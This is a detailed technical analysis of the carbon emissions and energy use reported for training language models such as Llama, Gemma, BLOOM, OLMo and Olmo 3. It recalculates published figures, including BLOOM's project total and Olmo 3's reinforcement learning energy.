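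Tokens explain only part of the increase for Llama 3.1 8B. It needed about 1.3 times as many operations as Llama 1 65B but used 1.4 times as many GPU-hours, even on the much faster H100. The H100s must have run well below their peak speed, or the hours must include work beyond one pass through the pretraining text, but Meta doesn't break the hours down. Each H100 hour is also counted at 700 watts, compared with 400 for the A100.

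Token count is an even poorer explanation for the 1B model's footprint, which is more than seven times that of Llama 1 7B, although training needed at most 1.7 times the operations. The 1B model has less than a hundredth of OPT's parameters, and its footprint is 107 tonnes, against 137 tonnes for OPT at the US average carbon intensity. The lower figure of 75 tonnes for OPT assumes a much cleaner grid and leaves out PUE, so comparing it with the 1B model's 107 tonnes is misleading.

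Part of the 1B model's training was distillation, in which a small model learns to match the outputs of larger ones, in this case Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The larger models supplied logits, the scores a model assigns to each possible next token, as targets. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* card lists 86,000 GPU-hours for generating logits but no emissions for them. The reported total of 240 tonnes is the sum of 107 for the 1B model and 133 for the 3B model, so it leaves out the logits. At the card's own rates, generating them would add about 25 tonnes for the two models together, or 10%.

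The 107 tonnes also exclude the training of the two teacher models, which together emitted 2,460 tonnes. Meta released both teachers as products and had already reported their emissions, so it would be wrong to attribute all of those emissions to the 1B model. Leaving them out gives the correct additional emissions for a developer that already has the teachers, but underestimates the emissions from building such a model from scratch.

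### Google's single totals

Google uses measured data, which Meta's calculation lacks, but publishes less of its data than Meta does. *Gemma* (2024) gives a single figure of about 131 tonnes for pretraining two open models, a 2B model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 7B model trained on 6 trillion. Google matched hourly energy readings from its data centres with hourly carbon data for the same sites, so it didn't have to assume that hardware ran at its rated power or use a national average for carbon intensity.

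The report doesn't include the energy in megawatt-hours, the carbon intensity or the split between the models. If emissions followed the number of training operations, the 7B model would account for about 114 of the 131 tonnes. The boundary is also unclear. Google scaled up the energy for what it took to "create and maintain the data center", which could mean ordinary overhead such as cooling or could include construction. (In the comparison table by Morrison, Na and colleagues, the 131 tonnes appear under "Gemma 2B & 9B", but the larger model is the 7B.)

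*Gemma 2* (2024) uses the same method and reports 1,247.61 tonnes for the next family. It gives neither the energy used nor the grid factor, so readers can't tell how much of the almost tenfold increase came from longer training, larger models or dirtier electricity.

Google had disclosed more two years earlier. *LaMDA* (2022) shows the whole calculation for a chatbot model. Training used 1,024 TPU chips for 57.7 days at 289 watts each, a power figure taken from measurements of an earlier model. With a PUE of 1.10, this comes to 451 MWh, or 25.2 tonnes at 0.056 kg per kilowatt-hour. Smaller models and fine-tuning added 0.7 tonnes. The paper compares the total with GPT-3's, which was 21 times as high, and attributes the difference mainly to LaMDA's cleaner electricity. At the US average grid factor used for Llama 1, LaMDA's main run would have emitted about 174 tonnes, almost the same as Llama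 1 65B.

### Who publishes figures

Developers of other open models adopted Llama 1's formula, and some improved on it. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) keeps the PUE of 1.1 and the 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour but replaces the GPU's rated power with average power, which works out at just under 300 watts per GPU. It reports 92,000 GPU-hours, 30 MWh and 11 tonnes. The K2 report also uses observed power, and it breaks down the total: 165.9 tonnes for pretraining, 4.2 for fine-tuning and 49.8 for the extra computing caused by loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Counting only the successful part of the run would have left out the loss-spike emissions, which add 30% to the pretraining figure.

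Such reporting continued into 2025, as with K2 and Llama 4, but it was never the norm. Most publicly available models come with no climate figures, according to Morrison, Na and colleagues, and developers of proprietary models rarely document even their energy use. When the same researchers calculated how many requests each model would have to answer before the resulting emissions equaled those from training, they left the result blank for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 because its training emissions weren't public.

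Because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclose little about their largest systems, published figures come disproportionately from open models and smaller runs. Llama 3.1 405B has the largest developer-reported footprint among the models here, at 8,930 tonnes, which is about a seventeenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

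## BLOOM: a breakdown of one run and its project

Luccioni and colleagues counted more of BLOOM's emissions than most developers count for their models. They posted the study in November 2022 and published it in a journal in June 2023. The study includes enough of the inputs for readers to check its totals, some of which need correcting.

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It was developed by BigScience, a workshop of more than a thousand researchers that ran from May 2021 to May 2022. The French computing centre IDRIS gave BigScience time on its supercomputer, Jean Zay. The final run took 118 days on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 48 servers.

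### The final run

The estimate for the final run has three parts.

| Part | Calculation | tCO2eq | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU electricity ("dynamic") | 1,082,990 GPU-hours × 400 W = 433 MWh, at 57 g/kWh | 24.7 | 49% |
| Idle power and infrastructure | 91 kW × 2,820 hours = 257 MWh, at 57 g/kWh | 14.6 | 29% |
| Hardware manufacture | 1,082,990 GPU-hours × about 10.4 g | 11.2 | 22% |
| Total | | 50.5 | 100% |

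The 400 watts is the A100's rated power. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't track the actual draw throughout the run, but they observed GPU utilisation close to 100%. They left out the servers' main processors, which they estimate use about a fortieth as much energy as the GPUs. They also didn't deduct anything for the waste heat that Jean Zay supplies to a nearby campus.

The paper reports 256,646 kWh for idle power and infrastructure but doesn't show the calculation. Dividing the GPU-hours by 384 gives 2,820 hours, and multiplying that by the 91 kilowatts of overhead from a power test gives exactly the reported figure. *BLOOM* reports that the project also kept four spare servers ready in case of hardware failures. The GPU-hours don't cover these servers, which would add at most about two tonnes.

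### The power test

Luccioni and colleagues measured the power drawn by the part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM. With the servers off but the network, storage and cooling running, it drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts. Training BLOOM added another 109 kilowatts on average, for a total of 200.

The published estimate uses the measured 27 and 64 kilowatts for the overhead, but replaces the measured 109 kilowatts with the GPUs' rated power of 153.6 kilowatts (384 × 400 watts). The table compares the published method with a recalculation that uses measured power throughout.

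| | As published | Recalculated from measured power |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (kW) | 27 | 27 |
| Idle servers (kW) | 64 | 64 |
| Training (kW) | 153.6 | 109 |
| Total (kW) | 244.6 | 200 |
| Energy over 2,820 hours (MWh) | 690 | 564 |
| Emissions from electricity (tCO2eq) | 39 | 32 |
| With hardware manufacture (tCO2eq) | 50.5 | 43 |

The published method implies an average draw 45 kilowatts (22%) higher than the test recorded. Most of the excess probably comes from counting the GPUs' idle power twice, once in their rating and once in the 64 kilowatts for idle servers. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an idle A100 draws 85 watts. At that rate, 384 idle GPUs would draw about 33 kilowatts, nearly three quarters of the gap. If the GPUs ran slightly below their rating, as A100s did in the training of K2, that would explain the rest.

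At the measured 109 kilowatts, dynamic power as defined in the test would therefore account for 17.5 tonnes of emissions, not 24.7. The recalculation also has a weakness, since the 200 kilowatts came from a series of tests and not from a meter that ran for all 118 days. But it uses one method for all the electricity.

Luccioni and colleagues also used a much simpler calculation to compare BLOOM with GPT-3, OPT and DeepMind's Gopher. They multiplied the GPUs' 433 MWh by a PUE of 1.2, which gives 520 MWh and about 30 tonnes. This is closer to the measured result than the published calculation is, because the errors from using rated power and from counting only PUE as overhead nearly cancel.

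A tutorial by InExtenso (2024), a French research project, reuses the power test to derive a factor for scaling up the energy of any computing job. It divides the total power of 200 kilowatts by the 109 kilowatts of dynamic power, which gives about 1.834, and presents this factor as more complete than PUE. But the factor is correct only for power above the idle level, and the tutorial also allows rated power as an input. For BLOOM, multiplying the GPUs' rated energy by 1.834 would give 794 MWh, about 40% more than the measured power implies.

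### Hardware and the French grid

The manufacturing estimate relies on substitute figures. BLOOM's servers were HPE Apollo machines, and the closest model with a published footprint was an HPE ProLiant, at about 2,500 kg of CO2eq without GPUs. Nvidia had published no footprint for the A100, so Luccioni and colleagues used 150 kg per GPU, a lower-bound estimate from a 2021 blog post about Amazon's cloud servers.

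IDRIS told them that it replaces its equipment after six years and keeps it busy 85% of the time. This gives each machine about 44,700 working hours over which to spread its manufacturing emissions:

- Servers: 2,500 kg over 44,700 hours is 0.056 kg per server-hour. With eight GPUs in each server, the run used about 135,000 server-hours, which makes 7.57 tonnes.
- GPUs: 150 kg over 44,700 hours is about 0.0034 kg per GPU-hour, which makes 3.64 tonnes for the run.

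Falk and colleagues tested the GPU figure by taking an A100 apart and analysing its materials. They arrived at 141 kg per card, including transport and disposal, which is close to the guess of 150 kg. The assumed working life makes more difference. They assumed three years of continuous use, which raises the GPUs' share for BLOOM from 3.6 to 5.8 tonnes. Their study doesn't cover the servers, which account for two thirds of the 11.2 tonnes.

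The 11.2 tonnes also exclude network switches, cooling equipment and other infrastructure, which may be a large omission. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) attributes more than half of the yearly manufacturing emissions of a newer part of Jean Zay to storage, cooling and power equipment.

BLOOM's hardware assumptions have carried over into studies of newer models. Morrison and colleagues cite the BLOOM study as one of two sources for the 0.013 kg of CO2e per GPU-hour they applied to Olmo 3. Adding an eighth of the server's 2,500 kg to the GPU's own 150 kg, and spreading the total over four years of continuous use, gives 0.0132 kg per hour. The hardware figure for Olmo 3, which was trained on H100s, therefore seems to be based on an ordinary HPE server and a guess about the A100.

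The carbon intensity affects the total more than any of these hardware assumptions. Luccioni and colleagues used 57 grams per kilowatt-hour for France. Falk and colleagues used 90 grams for the same country and year, and so put emissions from the GPUs' electricity at 38.9 tonnes instead of 24.7. They explain that the lower figure covers the electricity France generates but leaves out transmission losses and trade with neighbouring countries. Their own figure includes both, so it better matches the electricity Jean Zay consumed.

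At 90 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 564 MWh calculated from measured power would produce about 51 tonnes of emissions instead of 32. Adding the original 11.2 tonnes for hardware would bring the final run to 62 tonnes. Correcting only the power figure would therefore lower the published total of 50.5 tonnes, but correcting the grid's carbon intensity as well would raise it.

### The BigScience project

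The final run used less than a third of the project's computing time. BigScience members used 3.46 million GPU-hours in all, about 2.2 million on older V100 GPUs and 1.24 million on A100s. Luccioni and colleagues break down the electricity and its emissions as follows:

| Process | Energy (MWh) | tCO2eq | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176B (final run) | 433 | 24.7 | 37% |
| 104B model | 267 | 15.2 | 23% |
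| 1B model | 159 | 9.1 | 14% |
| 13B model | 87 | 5.0 | 7% |
| Other models | 64 | 3.7 | 6% |
| Benchmarking, data processing, tokenisation and similar work | 58 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 6B model | 52 | 3.0 | 4% |
| Model evaluation | 43 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Total | 1,163 | 66.3 | 100% |

These figures cover only the GPUs. They appear to be based on rated power, since 300 watts for each V100 and 400 for each A100 would give 1,156 MWh, almost the published total. The final run accounts for 37% of the energy but only 31% of the GPU-hours, because the V100 has a lower rating.

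The largest item after the final run is a 104-billion-parameter model trained as a trial. According to *BLOOM*, the team trained it on V100s in float16, a number format with a limited range, and the training became unstable and diverged. For the final run they switched to bfloat16, which has a wider range and is supported by the A100 but not the V100, and this solved the problem. The team used what it learned from the 104B model in the final run, but a figure for that run alone leaves out the 15 tonnes emitted in training the earlier model.

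The 1B model has a surprisingly large footprint for its size. The final run of the much larger LLaMA 7B used about 33 MWh of GPU electricity, so the 159 MWh listed for the 1B model must cover many runs. Small models let a team compare designs using little energy per run, but the total adds up over many runs.

The remaining 63% includes both development work for BLOOM and the training of smaller models that BigScience released and other people use, such as versions with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Attributing all 66.3 tonnes to the 176B model therefore overstates its footprint, but the 24.7 tonnes figure leaves out the experiments that shaped it. The breakdown doesn't separate trial runs from the training of models for release, so a precise division isn't possible.

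### Checking the project total

Luccioni and colleagues then added emissions from idle power and hardware manufacturing for the whole project and reported a total of 123.8 tonnes, which doesn't follow from their inputs.

They put hardware manufacture for the project at 35.9 tonnes, using the same rate per GPU-hour as for the final run. In the final run, idle power and infrastructure added 14.6 tonnes to the GPUs' 24.7. The same ratio gives about 39.3 tonnes for the project. The sum should therefore be:

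66.3 + 39.3 + 35.9 = about 141 tonnes

The paper instead reports 73.32 further tonnes for idle power and hardware, and a total of 123.82. The difference is exactly 50.50 tonnes, the total for the final run, so the researchers seem to have added the project's overheads to that figure instead of to the project's 66.29 tonnes of GPU electricity. That counts the final run's idle power and hardware (25.8 tonnes) twice and leaves out the GPU electricity for all the other experiments (41.6 tonnes). Adding 73.32 to 66.29 gives 139.6 tonnes, close to the 141 from the ratios.

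The 141-tonne total still mixes rated and measured power, as the final run's figure does. In the power test, the whole system drew 1.3 times the rated power of its GPUs. Applying that ratio to the project gives 86 tonnes for electricity and 122 with hardware. The published total of 124 tonnes is close to this only because the addition error lowered it by about 18 tonnes and mixing rated and measured power raised it by about 19.

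Both project totals are less certain than the total for the final run, because almost all of the other experiments ran on V100s, while the power test and the hardware assumptions are for A100 servers. An older server with a different number of GPUs could have a different idle draw and manufacturing footprint per GPU-hour.

### The figures in circulation

*BLOOM*, the paper that introduced the model, gives another total for the final run, 81 tonnes. Like the carbon study, it counts 25 tonnes for training and 11 for hardware, but it attributes 45 tonnes to idle power instead of 14.6. The 45 tonnes may be a mislabelled subtotal. Multiplying the GPUs' 24.7 tonnes by the ratio from the power test, 200 to 109, gives 45.3 tonnes for all the electricity, including the GPUs' own. If the number came from this calculation, the paper's total counts the GPUs' electricity twice and should be about 56 tonnes.

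*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* compared its own estimate with a range of "50–80", and the upper end of that range probably also comes from the 81 tonnes.

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the smallest emissions figure for BLOOM, listing it at 433 MWh and 24.7 tonnes. Both numbers cover only the GPUs, so they can be compared fairly with OPT's figures but not with GPT-3's, which include more than the GPUs.

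The table lists the published figures for BLOOM. Most of those for the final run are based on the same 1.08 million GPU-hours at 400 watts, but they differ in what else they include and which electricity grid is assumed.

| tCO2eq | Produced by | What it counts | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Luccioni and colleagues | Final run: GPUs at rated power | 57 |
| 27 | *LLaMA* | The same, with a PUE of 1.1 | 57 |
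| 30 | Luccioni and colleagues, repeated in *OLMo* | The same, with a PUE of 1.2 | 57 |
| 39 | Luccioni and colleagues | Final run: GPUs at rated power, plus measured idle power and infrastructure | 57 |
| 45 | Falk and colleagues | Final run: GPUs at rated power, plus their manufacture, transport and disposal | 90 |
| 50.5 | Luccioni and colleagues | The 39 tonnes, plus manufacture of servers and GPUs | 57 |
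| 66 | Luccioni and colleagues | Whole project: GPU electricity only | 57 |
| 81 | *BLOOM* | Final run with idle power and hardware; probably counts GPU electricity twice | 57 |
| 124 | Luccioni and colleagues | Whole project with idle power and hardware; their own ratios give about 141 | 57 |
| 183 | *LLaMA* | Final run: GPUs at rated power with a PUE of 1.1, moved to the average US grid | 385 |
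| 220 | *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* | Final run with hardware, modelled from public data | Assumed from the developer's country |

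## Power logs of whole projects: OLMo and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI logged the power its GPUs drew while it built its open OLMo models, whereas the BLOOM study had to use rated power. The institute kept records of experiments as well as final runs. In 2025, Morrison, Na and colleagues used these records to estimate emissions of 493 tonnes for an early series of models. A year later, Morrison and colleagues estimated 4,251 tonnes for the full Olmo 3 pipeline.

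### From one server's log to a project

The 2025 study covers models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters (the parameters a model uses for each token). The researchers recorded the GPU power of one server more than once a second and scaled the readings up to all the servers in the run. Each run used 2 to 128 servers, with eight H100s per server. One server is a reasonable sample in pretraining because all the servers process equal shares of the data in sync and pause together to save checkpoints.

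The researchers then multiplied the GPU energy by each site's PUE and carbon intensity. Most of the work ran on Jupiter, a cluster in Texas. Its operator gave a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, depending on how busy the cluster was, and the researchers used 1.2. The local utility, Austin Energy, reported 0.332 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, ran on Augusta, a cluster in Iowa. Its PUE had averaged 1.12 over the previous year. For its carbon intensity, the researchers used a state average of 0.351 kg per kilowatt-hour.

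The Texas value agrees with the US Environmental Protection Agency's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025), which lists 0.334 kg per kilowatt-hour for the main Texas grid. The Iowa value is less certain because it depends on how much of the grid is averaged. Power stations within Iowa emitted 0.288 kg per kilowatt-hour in 2023, when wind supplied 59% of the state's generation. The wider Midwestern grid region burns more coal and emitted 0.420 kg. The 13B model's final run would come to about 83 tonnes at the state rate and 121 at the regional rate, compared with the reported 101.

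The method counts only PUE as overhead and leaves out the equipment around the GPUs, so Morrison, Na and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. The formula also leaves out machines that sit idle between jobs, which the BLOOM study counted.

### The OLMo final runs

| Model | Energy (MWh) | tCO2eq |
|---|---|---|
| Five unreleased models, 20M to 700M | 17 | 7 |
| OLMo 1B | 30 | 10 |
| Unreleased 7B model | 67 | 22 |
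| OLMo 7B, first run | 149 | 0 |
| OLMo 7B, twin run | 114 | 70 |
| OLMo 7B, 2024 updates | 95 | 32 |
| OLMoE (1B active parameters, 7B in total) | 54 | 18 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 157 | 52 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 230 | 101 |
| Total | 913 | 312 |

The two original OLMo 7B runs didn't use either cluster. The first ran on renewable power in Finland, so it adds 149 MWh to the total but no emissions. At the Texas rate, it would have added 49 tonnes. The second run emitted 70 tonnes, which works out to about 0.61 kg per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice the Texas rate.

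Energy followed active parameters more closely than total parameters. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, used about 11 MWh per trillion tokens, compared with 10 for OLMo 1B and 39 for OLMo 2 7B, which has about as many total parameters as OLMoE. The relationship was weaker among the smallest models. The 700M model has 35 times as many parameters as the 20M model but used only ten times the energy on the same number of tokens.

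The Allen Institute trained six of the models in the table for internal experiments and never released them. Under a strict definition of the final training run, their 29 tonnes of emissions count as development.

### The OLMo experiments

Morrison, Na and colleagues counted 813 development runs. They used these runs to stabilise training, compare ways of initialising the models, test recipes for mid-training, and choose settings and data mixtures. Some were scaling-law experiments, in which researchers train a set of small models to predict how a larger one will perform. In the table below, the 1B row is the total minus the other rows, and the last column is energy divided by GPU-hours.

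| Model size | Runs | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) | tCO2eq | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1B | 20 | 29,000 | 19 | 6 | 660 |
| 1B | 227 | 164,000 | 109 | 36 | 660 |
| 7B | 375 | 269,000 | 196 | 65 | 730 |
| 13B | 156 | 191,000 | 116 | 46 | 610 |
| Mixture of experts | 35 | 27,000 | 19 | 6 | 700 |
| Total | 813 | 680,000 | 459 | 159 | |

The 375 experimental runs at 7B averaged about half a megawatt-hour each, a three-hundredth of the energy used in the final OLMo 2 7B run, but together they used more than that run.

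Development emitted about half as much as the final runs, or 34% of the combined total. If the six unreleased models count as development, its share rises to 40%.

### Which energy figures include the building

The last column of the development table lists 730 watts for the 7B experiments. An H100 can't sustain more than its rated 700 watts, so that figure must already include PUE. Dividing by the PUE of 1.2 gives 607 watts, which is consistent with the more than 600 watts the researchers logged for OLMo 2 7B. The 13B experiments are already at 607 watts before any division, so their 116 MWh must be GPU energy alone.

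The emissions column confirms this. For the 7B experiments, 196 MWh × 0.332 gives the published 65 tonnes without multiplying by PUE. The 13B experiments match their published 46 tonnes only when PUE is included (116 MWh × 1.12 × 0.351).

The same test works for most of the final runs. OLMo 2 7B's 157 MWh, for example, includes PUE, since 157 × 0.332 gives the published 52 tonnes. OLMo 2 13B doesn't fit either pattern. Its 230 MWh would give 81 tonnes if it included PUE and 90 if it didn't, but the published figure is 101.

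Either of two mistakes could explain the gap. The researchers may have multiplied by the PUE twice, in which case the run emitted 90 tonnes. Or the GPUs may have used about 257 MWh, and the researchers got the 230 MWh in the energy column by dividing by the PUE instead of multiplying. In that case, the 101 tonnes would be correct.

The choice between these explanations changes the 312-tonne total by only 11 tonnes. It matters more to anyone reusing the energy figures, because the 913 MWh total counts only GPU energy for one model but includes the building's energy use for others. Counted consistently, the total is about 940 MWh under the first explanation and 970 MWh under the second.

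Hardware manufacture added 22 tonnes, bringing the project's total to 493 tonnes. The researchers calculated the 22 tonnes by multiplying 1.65 million GPU-hours by 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, a rate they had derived from the BLOOM study. The GPU-hour count probably leaves out the two original 7B runs. Subtracting the 680,000 hours of development leaves 970,000, and dividing the energy of all the final runs by those hours gives an average of more than 800 watts per GPU before the building's overhead. Excluding the energy of those two runs brings the average down to a plausible level. Counting their hours would change the project's total by a few tonnes at most.

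### Olmo 3 and the full pipeline

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7B and 32B, and each size has an instruction-following version (Instruct) and a reasoning version (Think). Morrison and colleagues put the electricity for the whole project at 12.3 gigawatt-hours and divide its emissions into four parts:

| Part | GPU-hours | tCO2eq | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million (H100) | 647 | 15% |
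| Development | 6.85 million (H100) | 2,757 | 65% |
| Data generation | 4.87 million (half of an AMD MI250X) | 675 | 16% |
| Hardware manufacture | | 172 | 4% |
| Total | | 4,251 | 100% |

The total is 6.6 times the figure for the final runs, which is the part most developers would report. It is also more than eight times the 493 tonnes for the earlier series, though part of the increase comes from a change of method.

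The hardware figure is the roughest of the four. It uses the same 0.013 kg for every GPU-hour, so each half of an AMD chip counts as a whole H100. About 63 of the 172 tonnes come from those AMD hours, for which the rate is little more than a placeholder because it was derived from servers with Nvidia GPUs.

### The factor of 1.74

The method now includes a factor of 1.74 for the equipment around the GPUs, which the 2025 study left out. It accounts for about 1,735 of the 4,079 tonnes from electricity.

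Epoch AI based both estimates behind the factor on Nvidia documents, not meter readings. It took the 1.53 for the rest of the server from the specifications of the GB200 NVL72, a rack of newer chips, and the 1.14 for other equipment from Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of them.

Multiplying the power the GPUs drew in Olmo 3's pretraining by 1.53 gives 7.6 to 7.9 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server. Newkirk and colleagues measured a maximum of about 7.8 kilowatts for H100 servers. The factor therefore works well for pretraining on H100s, although it may be slightly too high. These measurements don't test the factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the servers.

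The factor is less suitable when the GPUs are mostly waiting. Multiplying by 1.74 assumes that the power used by fans, processors and memory falls in proportion to the power used by the GPUs, but much of that equipment keeps running. The factor adds 444 watts for other equipment when a GPU draws 600 watts, but only 157 watts when it draws 212, as in part of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. If the other equipment drew 444 watts per GPU in both cases, the project total would rise by about 60 tonnes, or a little over 1%. This is close to an upper limit, since some of the equipment does slow down with the GPUs.

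### Final runs, stage by stage

Morrison and colleagues list GPU-hours and energy for every stage of the final runs. The table gives emissions for the two model sizes combined. The last column is the energy divided by the GPU-hours and by the overheads, rounded to the nearest 10 watts.

| Stage | Energy, 7B (MWh) | Energy, 32B (MWh) | Emissions, both (tCO2eq) | Watts per GPU, 7B / 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
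| **Shared by both versions** | | | | |
| Pretraining | 304.0 | 1,422.7 | 573.2 | 620 / 650 |
| Mid-training | 5.0 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 500 / 670 |
| Long-context extension | 3.5 | 26.6 | 10.0 | 350 / 540 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 2.9 | 24.9 | 9.2 | 580 / 660 |
| **Think only** | | | | |
| Preference optimisation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 320 / 360 |
| Reinforcement learning: trainer | 2.2 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 220 / 210 |
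| Reinforcement learning: generator | 6.1 | 85.8 | 30.5 | 600 / 600 |
| **Instruct only** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 560 / 650 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 320 / 270 |
| Reinforcement learning: trainer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 160 / 130 |
| Reinforcement learning: generator | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 600 / 600 |
| **Total** | 328.5 | 1,618.8 | 646.5 | |

Pretraining accounts for 89% of the energy used in the final runs, and pretraining the 32B model alone accounts for 73%. All post-training, including the shared fine-tuning, accounts for about 7%. A study that covered only pretraining would therefore miss little of the final runs' emissions but most of the whole project's.

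The 32B figures include a few runs that weren't needed for the 7B model. The team mid-trained the 32B model twice. They also fine-tuned it twice on reasoning examples, at different learning rates, and merged the results into one model. Both fine-tuning runs belong in the final total because they contributed to the released model.

An estimate based on the rated 700 watts per GPU would be 8% too high for the 32B model's pretraining but more than five times too high for its Instruct trainer. The generators' power was not logged. Their reported energy works out to exactly 600 watts per GPU in all four cases, so the researchers, who call it an estimate, appear to have assumed that value.

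### The energy cost of a reasoning model

Post-training the 32B Think model took 98.5 MWh, 17 times the 5.7 MWh for its Instruct counterpart. Nearly all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which runs on two separate groups of GPUs. The generator group runs the current model to write the answers. The trainer group uses the scores from the automatic check to adjust the model's parameters, and the generator group continues with the adjusted model.

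Writing the answers takes longer than training on them because a language model produces text one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. The trainer can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Reasoning models widen this gap because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The Think models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could be as long as 32,768.

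| 32B model | Think | Instruct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by the trainer (billions) | 18.7 | 0.56 | 33 |
| Generator GPU-hours | 68,500 | 2,853 | 24 |
| Generator energy (MWh) | 85.8 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Trainer energy (MWh) | 12.1 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning and preference optimisation (MWh) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Total (MWh) | 98.5 | 5.7 | 17 |

The generator used 87% of the Think model's post-training energy. It does the same work as a server answering users' questions and uses a similar amount of energy per token. Morrison and colleagues attribute the high total to the number and length of the answers, which the model must produce repeatedly during training.

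The trainer's long waits are hard to avoid. The team had already given the 32B Think run 2.5 generator GPU-hours for every trainer GPU-hour, but more generators can't fully solve the problem, because a few very long answers hold up the rest. Several software changes reduced the waste. Continuous batching, for example, starts a new answer as soon as any other finishes, instead of waiting for the longest in a group. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this avoided a 54% loss. They also let the generator keep writing while the trainer updated the model.

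The ratio of 17 doesn't depend much on the assumed power of the generators. If they drew 500 watts instead of 600, both totals would fall and the ratio would still be about 17. It depends much more on the choice of models and on what counts as post-training:

- For the 7B models, Think used 8.5 MWh and Instruct 4.6, a ratio of only 1.8. The Think trainer processed about 13 times as many tokens, but its generator ran for only 1.5 times as many GPU-hours.
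- Both versions of the 32B model also went through the same fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which improved the Instruct model's mathematics and coding. Adding those 24.9 MWh to each side reduces the ratio from 17 to 4.
- Counting everything from pretraining onwards, the 32B Think model took 1,613 MWh and the Instruct model 1,520, a difference of 6%.

The 98.5 MWh is the relevant figure for someone choosing whether to add a reasoning version to an existing base model. Across both model sizes, reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 on complex reasoning, compared with the preceding stage. The base model matters far more to someone estimating the total footprint of a finished reasoning model at this scale. That balance would change if reinforcement learning grew faster than pretraining. Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement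 learning to grow, because models that use tools and carry out long tasks need to generate even more text during training.

### Development, stage by stage

Reinforcement learning used about 8% of the GPU-hours in the final runs but 17% in the whole project, which includes development. The table gives the hours on H100s and excludes data generation.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share |
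|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training, long context and data mixtures | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: trainer | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: generator | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

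Every stage after pretraining has a development share above 91%. The final runs in these stages are short, but the team still has to choose data, settings and methods for each one. For mid-training, trials of many data recipes and mixtures took 39 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs. For reinforcement learning, the experiments took 11 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, and included tests of different ways of rewarding and generating answers.

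A stage with a high development share can still have a small footprint. Preference optimisation has the second-highest share but accounts for only 1% of all development hours. Pretraining has the lowest share but accounts for the most hours, 41%, because its final runs were very large and its experiments took more than twice as long as those runs. Mid-training and data mixtures account for another 35%.

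The extra training stages, which Morrison and colleagues cite, explain only part of the growth of development since the earlier OLMo models. Development took 41% of all GPU-hours in the earlier project and 68.5% of the hours for pretraining alone in Olmo 3. The Allen Institute therefore also did more experiments relative to its final pretraining runs, although the comparison is rough because the 2025 study didn't separate the stages.

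GPUs drew slightly less power during development than during the final runs. Dividing development's 2,757 tonnes by the carbon intensity, the overheads and the hours gives about 580 watts per GPU, compared with 628 for the final runs. This is consistent with the larger role in development of reinforcement learning, which leaves trainers idle some of the time. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours could scale up the final runs' emissions and overestimate development emissions by just 8%.

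### Testing the data-generation figure

The Allen Institute generated training data for Olmo 3 on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. As part of this work, it discarded problems that were too easy to be useful in reinforcement learning. Each of Frontier's AMD MI250X chips contains two dies that software treats as separate GPUs, and the 4.87 million hours count each die separately.

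The published 675 tonnes can be reproduced exactly:

4,866,064 hours × 0.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 × 0.332 kg/kWh = 675 tonnes

The PUE and the carbon intensity are from the Texas cluster, and the 1.74 is from an Nvidia system. Only the hours and the 200 watts describe Frontier. Readers can check every input except the hours against data on Frontier itself.

**Power per die.** The figure of 200 watts is plausible. The maximum for a whole MI250X is 560 watts, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), which makes 280 per die. Karimi, Maiterth and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale*, ran a benchmark on the same chips. When memory speed limited the work, a chip drew about 380 watts, or 190 per die. Generating text is often this kind of work, because the chip has to read the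 model's parameters from memory for every new token. Three months of Frontier's logs also show that its GPUs spent half their working hours at 200 to 420 watts per chip. (A table in the same paper gives 560 watts as the limit for each die, but the benchmarks show that it applies to the whole chip.)

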